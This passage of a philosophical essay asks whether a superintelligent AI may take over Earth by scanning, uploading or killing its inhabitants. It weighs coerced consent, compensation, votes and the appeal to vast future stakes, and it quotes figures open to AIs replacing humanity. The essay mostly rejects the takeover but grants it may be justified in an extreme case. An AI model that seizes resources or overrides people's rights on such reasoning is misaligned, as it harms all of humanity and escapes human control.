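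In the same way, if the AI has no right to repurpose the Earth, the teacher can't give it one by asking to be scanned. But because she asked, destroying her without a scan would wrong her further. So the AI could be forbidden to take the planet and still have a strong duty to scan her if it is going to take it anyway. An AI that could build on Mercury instead with almost no loss is probably in this position.

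The AI also can't rely on what would have been permissible if it had fewer options. Pummer credits Graham with a counterexample in which you can save five people by either killing or paralysing a bystander as a means. The bystander would consent to being killed, but only if there were no other way to save the five. Killing would be permissible if it were your only option, but that doesn't permit you to paralyse the bystander, who hasn't consented to it. Similarly, people might agree to give up the Earth if nothing else could save fifty billion other minds. That wouldn't permit the AI to take the Earth, or to scan them, if it had another way to save those minds.

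Calling the deaths a side effect doesn't settle whether repurposing is like Turn, either. Kamm discusses Foot's case of a doctor who could save five patients with a gas that would kill a bystander. The death would be a side effect, but releasing the gas still seems wrong. In a contrasting case, turning a platform would carry five people out of a trolley's path, but their weight in the new place would start a rockslide that kills someone. Kamm thinks turning the platform may be permissible, because the death results from the five being safe rather than from the means used to save them.

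If this is right, factories that destroy a town look more like the gas, because they are tools for producing some later good. Cutting off the Earth's sunlight is harder to classify, because the collectors kill people without touching them, by changing their surroundings. Kamm thinks that releasing a harmless gas might be permissible if it only shifted the air so that existing germs reached someone. But she finds problems with her own principle, so it would be a weak basis for a decision about a planet.

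Pummer tentatively accepts a further condition, that the agent would otherwise have done the more harmful thing. Suppose that if you didn't hurl the bystander, you would leave them alone rather than turn the trolley. Hurling then spares them nothing, and their preference for being hurled over being hit probably can't justify it. This condition creates difficulties for an AI so conscientious that it would never take the Earth without scanning everyone first. Without its scanner, it would leave the teacher at home with forty years ahead of her, so it can't defend the scan as a substitute for killing her. Pummer notes that Kamm disagrees with this condition, since she thinks it is enough that the agent could have done the more harmful thing.

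How much the teacher's agreement counts also depends on the source of the threat. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, compares paying a thug who threatens to beat you up with hiring a bodyguard to protect you from him. You would rather pay than get hurt in both cases, but only the bodyguard is entitled to keep the money. Enoch explains the difference by what the person you paid owed you. The thug owed you the option of keeping your money and being left in peace, and you never agreed to pay him instead of having that option.

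If the AI wrongly threatens the teacher's planet, she is in the same position when she agrees to let it scan her. She prefers a scan to dying under a factory, but the AI owed her a life in which it did neither. A rescue team that had no part in the construction and couldn't stop it would not owe her that, so her consent to a scan by that team, even with the same machine, could be valid.

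## Rights, consent and compensation

The schoolteacher can complain that the AI had no right to destroy her brain and upload her, even if the optimists about uploading are right and she survives. She could still make this complaint if the AI started her upload an hour later, gave her a pleasant life for as long as she wanted one, and eventually left her better off than if she had stayed on Earth.

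A complaint like hers depends on whether she has been wronged, as well as on how much she has been harmed. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) gives the example of A, who has a crush on B and is heartbroken when B gets together with C. C has hurt A but hasn't wronged A, because A has no right to decide whom C sees. A stranger who pinches you does you little harm but still wrongs you. You would be entitled to grab their wrist to stop them, and afterwards they would owe you an apology and perhaps compensation. An AI that did the teacher's job better than she could might hurt her without wronging her. Taking her brain apart without permission would wrong her as the pinch wrongs you, but on an enormously larger scale.

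### What a forced scan takes from someone who survives it

A forced scan violates the teacher's right to decide what others do to her body, and a destructive scan destroys the whole body. If a surgeon removes a healthy appendix during an unrelated operation, the patient can object even if the appendix would have burst ten years later.

The scan also takes away some of her liberty. On Earth, she can quit her job, move to another town or stop speaking to her neighbours, and she doesn't need anyone to make this possible. An upload can go only where the software allows. The AI might let her do far more than she could on Earth, but only for as long as it chose to.

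She also loses control of her home and her future. She may have meant to retire to the coast, or to live on the same street all her life, but the AI has picked a different life for her. A beautiful simulated coast would make this less bad, but the AI would still have made the choice for her.

A non-destructive scan avoids some of these problems but gives the AI a record of everything she remembers. Whoever holds the record could run a copy and ask it questions she would never answer. Scanning her without her consent would wrong her even if it left her unharmed, just as secretly photographing someone's diary wrongs them even though they still have the diary.

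### Agreeing to a scan when refusal means death

The AI could ask people before uploading or archiving them, and some might agree. But Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) treat it as common ground that consent is invalid when given to the person doing the coercing. For example, travellers don't validly consent to give the highwayman Dick Turpin their money when he threatens to kill them if they refuse. Kiener, in *Coercion*, says the same about people coerced into agreeing to a medical procedure.

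Consent can be invalid even when nobody is making a threat. This matters because the AI might say that it isn't threatening the teacher, since it will build regardless of her answer and is telling her about the scan for her own good. In a similar case from Dougherty, Angry knows that they will lose control and smash Victim's glasses unless Victim agrees to be pinched. Angry kindly warns Victim, who agrees. The consent is invalid even though Angry isn't trying to manipulate Victim, and it would still be invalid if Victim had heard about Angry's habits from somebody else. Dougherty's explanation is that the person receiving consent also imposes a penalty for refusal, and the victim has a legitimate complaint about that penalty.

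The teacher's careful, free choice between the options she had isn't enough to make her consent to the scan valid. Dougherty compares two ways in which someone might get into the VIP area of a struggling club. They could say that they will otherwise stop coming, or that they will otherwise spread false rumours, and either would cost the club $1,000. The owner's decision is equally voluntary in both cases, but the consent is valid only in the first, because customers may stay away but may not spread lies. So whether the teacher's consent is valid depends on whether the AI may take the planet, which means that her consent can't also be what gives it permission to do so.

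The AI might reply that it has made the teacher an offer, because a scan is better for her than dying under a factory. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has compared the victim's situation with a baseline, usually how things stood before the demand. The AI has made her much worse off than she was the day before it decided to build, but the scan looks like a favour if the baseline is the day after construction began. Using the later baseline would let an AI turn any threat into an offer by starting construction before it spoke to anyone, which is a good reason to use the earlier one.

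Consent given under threat can be valid if the threat comes from someone other than the person receiving the consent. In another of Dougherty's cases, a bully will smash Victim's vase unless a bystander smashes Victim's teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully, so Victim asks the bystander to smash the teapot. The bystander does nothing wrong by agreeing. Enoch's bodyguard and a rescue team with a scanner are in the same position.

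Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent given under a third party's threat is valid if the person's options include everything the recipient of the consent has a duty to offer. Suppose one AI does the construction and another does the scanning. If the scanning AI could easily stop the construction, it presumably ought to offer the teacher the option of staying at home, and without that option her consent to the scan wouldn't be enough. An AI therefore couldn't avoid the problem by dividing the work between two systems it controlled.

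### Children and people who refuse

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Young children can't consent to a scan, so their parents would have to decide for them, under the same threat that makes the parents' own consent invalid. A parent can still choose the least bad option for a child. If the child will otherwise die in three weeks, a parent who is unsure whether the upload would be the same person has good reason to accept the scan, provided the AI will treat the upload well and let it stop running if it chooses.

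Some parents would refuse because they believed the scan would kill their child. Courts sometimes order blood transfusions for children whose parents object on religious grounds, while letting adults refuse them for themselves. An AI might cite this to justify scanning a child against the parents' wishes. But everyone agrees that a child who has had a transfusion is the same child, whereas many philosophers share these parents' view of uploading. The AI would be overruling the parents on a question it may be no better able to settle than they are.

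The teacher's brother is an adult, so he can refuse the scan for himself. If the AI doesn't scan him but builds over his house, it has respected his right over his brain but violated most of his other rights.

The AI might hold a vote. In some places, a large majority of the owners in a block of flats can force the rest to sell, and the AI could claim a similar mandate if three-quarters of humanity chose to be uploaded. But an outvoted owner gets money and can buy another flat. The brother believes he would lose his life, and he could not move to another planet instead.

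A better plan would be to offer uploads to everyone and let those who refused stay. The AI could then use the land the volunteers left behind, as long as this didn't make the rest of the planet unlivable. The volunteers' consent could be valid because they could refuse without losing anything they had a right to keep.

### What people would accept on reflection

If actual consent fails, the AI might rely on what people would agree to if they thought about it. In Dougherty's most favourable case for this defence, D is about to fall asleep in a meeting, which would get them into serious trouble with their boss. E notices and kicks D under the table. D has a right against being kicked, but E doesn't wrong D, because E acts for D's sake and in a way that D would authorise.

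That justification depends on the circumstances. E can't discuss the matter without the boss noticing, and E didn't create the danger. Doctors operate on unconscious accident victims for similar reasons. If an asteroid were going to hit Earth in an hour, a rescuer could reasonably scan people in their sleep because most of them would want it. But the AI has time to ask, and the danger comes from its own construction. If it doesn't ask because it expects people to refuse, it can hardly claim that they would have agreed.

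The AI also has to specify what people would compare the scan with. The teacher would accept an upload rather than die, but she might well refuse one if she could stay at home. Redwood Research's essay counts an upload as a death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection, but it uses a stricter test for voluntary extinction. It doesn't count humanity as having gone extinct if people make an informed decision to stop existing "while they could have persisted". An AI that leaves people no way to persist on Earth can't meet that condition by predicting that they would prefer an upload to death.

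Approval after the scan also doesn't show that the scan was justified. After a happy century in a simulation, the teacher's upload might be glad that the AI scanned her, just as someone who met their spouse in a refugee camp can be glad of how their life turned out without thinking that the war was justified. What people would accept on reflection is useful evidence of how badly the AI has harmed them, but it justifies scanning them only if the AI can't ask them and isn't responsible for the danger.

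### What surveys of attitudes to uploading measure

An AI might still try to estimate how many people would agree. In 2018, the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published four studies of moral attitudes to uploading in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* In these studies, 952 people read a story about a scientist who sends tiny machines into his own brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Respondents then rated what he had done on seven-point scales.

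| Study | Respondents | How the researchers found them | What differed between versions of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 | Online, in the United States | Nothing |
| Study 1 | 160 | At a public library in Finland | Whether he moved to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain |
| Study 2 | 221 | At the same library | Whether his heart stopped as well as his brain, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards |
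| Study 3 | 303 | Through Finnish student associations | Nothing |

None of the changes to the story had a statistically significant effect on approval. People who knew more science fiction were more approving, and people who cared more about moral purity were less so.

Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people see uploading as extending life rather than as dying, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The scientist's brain stopped in both versions of Study 2, so the experiment didn't compare his death with his clear survival. They also report that people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, but they describe higher scores on the suicide scale as meaning more acceptance of suicide, which would reverse that result. People with more anxiety about death were more approving of uploading, which fits the life-extension interpretation better.

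*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall et al., 2023) found lukewarm approval among a larger sample of 1,007 people who responded to a similar story. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among those who believed there was no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in one. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) had already reported that approval was associated with Machiavellianism and utilitarian moral attitudes. The two papers apparently used the same respondents, so they shouldn't count as separate samples.

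These answers are weak evidence of whether people would consent to a scan. The scientist in the story uploads himself voluntarily and under no threat, and he could change his mind and still have an Earth to live on. He also wakes up in the computer, which presupposes that he survives the upload. And respondents are judging someone else's choice. Approving of it doesn't mean they consent to being scanned, just as admiring a stranger who donated a kidney doesn't mean they consent to giving up one of their own.

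Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people whether they would upload if their own body were dying. 38% were willing, up from just over a quarter of 82 people in a 2020 survey. The later respondents had watched clips about two fictional uploads, and there was no control group, so the clips may have affected their answers. 28% would accept surviving as a copy. People who have thought more about preservation also disagree. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

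If only 38% of people would upload when their body was dying, an AI should expect many healthy people to refuse. But even if 99% of people accepted a fair offer, the AI would not have permission from the other 80 million.

### Nozick on crossing a boundary and paying afterwards

Governments sometimes take people's land without their agreement and pay them for it. The AI could claim to be doing the same, with the upload as compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers a general version of this defence. He treats rights as a boundary around each person and asks why others shouldn't be free to cross it if they fully compensate the victim, so that the victim is no worse off than without the crossing.

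One of his objections concerns who gets the gains. Suppose you would sell your house for no less than $300,000, and a developer would pay up to $1 million. If the developer can demolish it first and compensate you afterward, you get $300,000, but if the developer has to ask, you can negotiate for more or refuse. Similarly, an upload exactly as good as the teacher's life on Earth gives her only the minimum she would have accepted, while the AI keeps the rest of what it gains from the planet.

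Nozick also points out that people would live in fear if anyone could attack them and pay later. You might dread having your arm broken next month even if you knew you would be paid generously. People who fear an attack that never comes receive nothing. The AI could compensate the people it uploads for their fear, but it couldn't compensate people who spent their last weeks dreading the scanners and died of something else before being scanned.

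Killing is the clearest case where compensation afterwards fails, because the victim isn't there to receive it. Courts can award money to a dead person's family, but that compensates the family for its own loss, and the AI in this scenario is scanning the family too.

If the teacher survives as her upload, this objection disappears because she is there to receive the payment, but the other two still apply. Nozick is also more willing to allow boundary crossings without prior consent when finding the affected people and negotiating with them would be very expensive or impossible. This reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence that can scan everyone, since it can also find and talk to everyone.

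### Who receives the upload's good life

Suppose the teacher would have had forty more good years on Earth, and her upload has four hundred that are just as good. If the upload is the teacher, she has gained 360 years, but if it is somebody else, she has lost forty and a new person has four hundred.

| View of value | If the upload is the teacher | If the upload is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | She is 360 years better off | She loses 40 years, and nothing makes up for it |
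| Total view | The world is 360 years better off | The world is 360 years better off |

If the upload is a new person, then on the usual person-affecting view its happiness doesn't compensate anyone, because the teacher isn't there to enjoy it. But if Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters in survival, the teacher might reasonably regard the upload's life as compensation almost as good as more life of her own, even if the upload isn't her.

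On the total view, the upload's happiness can outweigh the teacher's loss, but outweighing a loss is different from compensating someone for it. Nozick argues that there are only separate people, not a larger being that loses something in one person and gains it back in another, so when we sacrifice one person for others, only the others benefit. Creating a happy new upload may be very good, but it doesn't compensate the teacher whose brain the AI destroyed.

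The AI could try to allow for doubt about whether an upload is the same person by offering more years of life. If the chance is 0.5, offering eighty years for every forty it takes would be fair compensation in expectation. But everyone would get twice what they lost if the psychological theory of identity is right, and nothing if survival requires the original brain. Someone might choose to take that gamble, but the AI has no right to take it on their behalf.

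### What an archive or upload leaves out

So far, the AI has dealt with people individually. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process of a species ending, and being extinct, the condition afterwards. On what Torres calls equivalence views, human extinction is bad only because of the process, which may involve suffering and cut people's lives short. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, such as future generations, the chance to finish scientific work, and people to enjoy art.

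If uploading preserves people, it could prevent most of the deaths from extinction, but not the fear beforehand. Torres notes that people often comfort each other by saying that something isn't the end of the world, which wouldn't help if the world were ending. Archiving people would do even less to prevent extinction's further losses, because nobody could have children or finish scientific work until someone ran the scans.

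Running uploads together would keep much more of human life going, but some losses would remain. If the teacher accepts the scan and her brother refuses, she survives without him. In Thornton and colleagues' study, being there for loved ones was the most appealing thing about uploading, so this would be a serious loss even for an enthusiast. An AI could also separate people without losing anyone, for example by running the teacher now and her best friend in a thousand years.

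The teacher might also have wanted a child. She has lost the chance to be a mother, even if a child who never exists has lost nothing. The AI could let uploads create new minds and bring them up, though it would then control who could have children and what the children were like.

Shared institutions are harder to preserve than the people in them. If the AI gave each upload a private paradise, it would save everyone but end every school, choir and parliament. Similarly, dam builders could give every family in a flooded valley a better house and still destroy their village by scattering them across the country. If the AI ran the uploads in a shared world, they could hold elections, but their parliament would have little authority if the computer's owner could overrule it.

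Finally, the AI in this scenario scans people but not animals. The teacher's dog and all wild animals die with the biosphere. People who think human extinction would be good because it would stop humans from destroying nature have no reason to welcome this scenario, since the AI destroys nature too.

### Whether vast stakes can override rights

Many people who believe in rights think that a great enough catastrophe can override them. Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, but he leaves open whether they hold when respecting them would lead to moral horror. A defender of the AI could argue that losing a civilisation of trillions of happy minds would be such a catastrophe.

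Some technologists have been willing to contemplate humans losing everything. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who imagines AIs killing everyone and asks whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". They also cite a report that the Google co-founder Larry Page expected different kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and that he called Elon Musk a speciesist for objecting.

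Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humans should someday build minds that surpass them, and say they care about the welfare of such minds whatever they are made of. But they call it "supervillain behavior" to kill everyone who gets in the way of one's vision of the future. This seems a good answer to Sutton. Humans might not be the final form of intelligent life, and that might be fine, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to kill the humans alive now. People could have successors without being killed by them, as parents do.

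Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a hastily built superintelligence would create anything valuable. That objection doesn't apply to an AI that would build a flourishing civilisation, but such an AI still has to show that respecting people's rights would be catastrophic. If it could build almost the same civilisation elsewhere, the size of that civilisation is no reason to override anyone's rights on Earth.

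Suppose, though, that fifty billion existing minds will die unless the AI takes the planet, and there is no alternative. The AI may then be justified in taking it, but it still owes people something. In Dougherty's example, F threatens to shoot G unless G kicks H. G is justified in kicking H, and H can't reasonably resent it. But H still has a complaint, and G owes H an apology and, if possible, compensation, because G isn't entitled to make H bear the harm of G's escape from F's threat. Likewise, the AI would owe the teacher as good a life as it could give her, and it couldn't present her upload as a gift. If it wasn't sure that an upload would be her, it should offer her a habitat where she could keep living in her own body.
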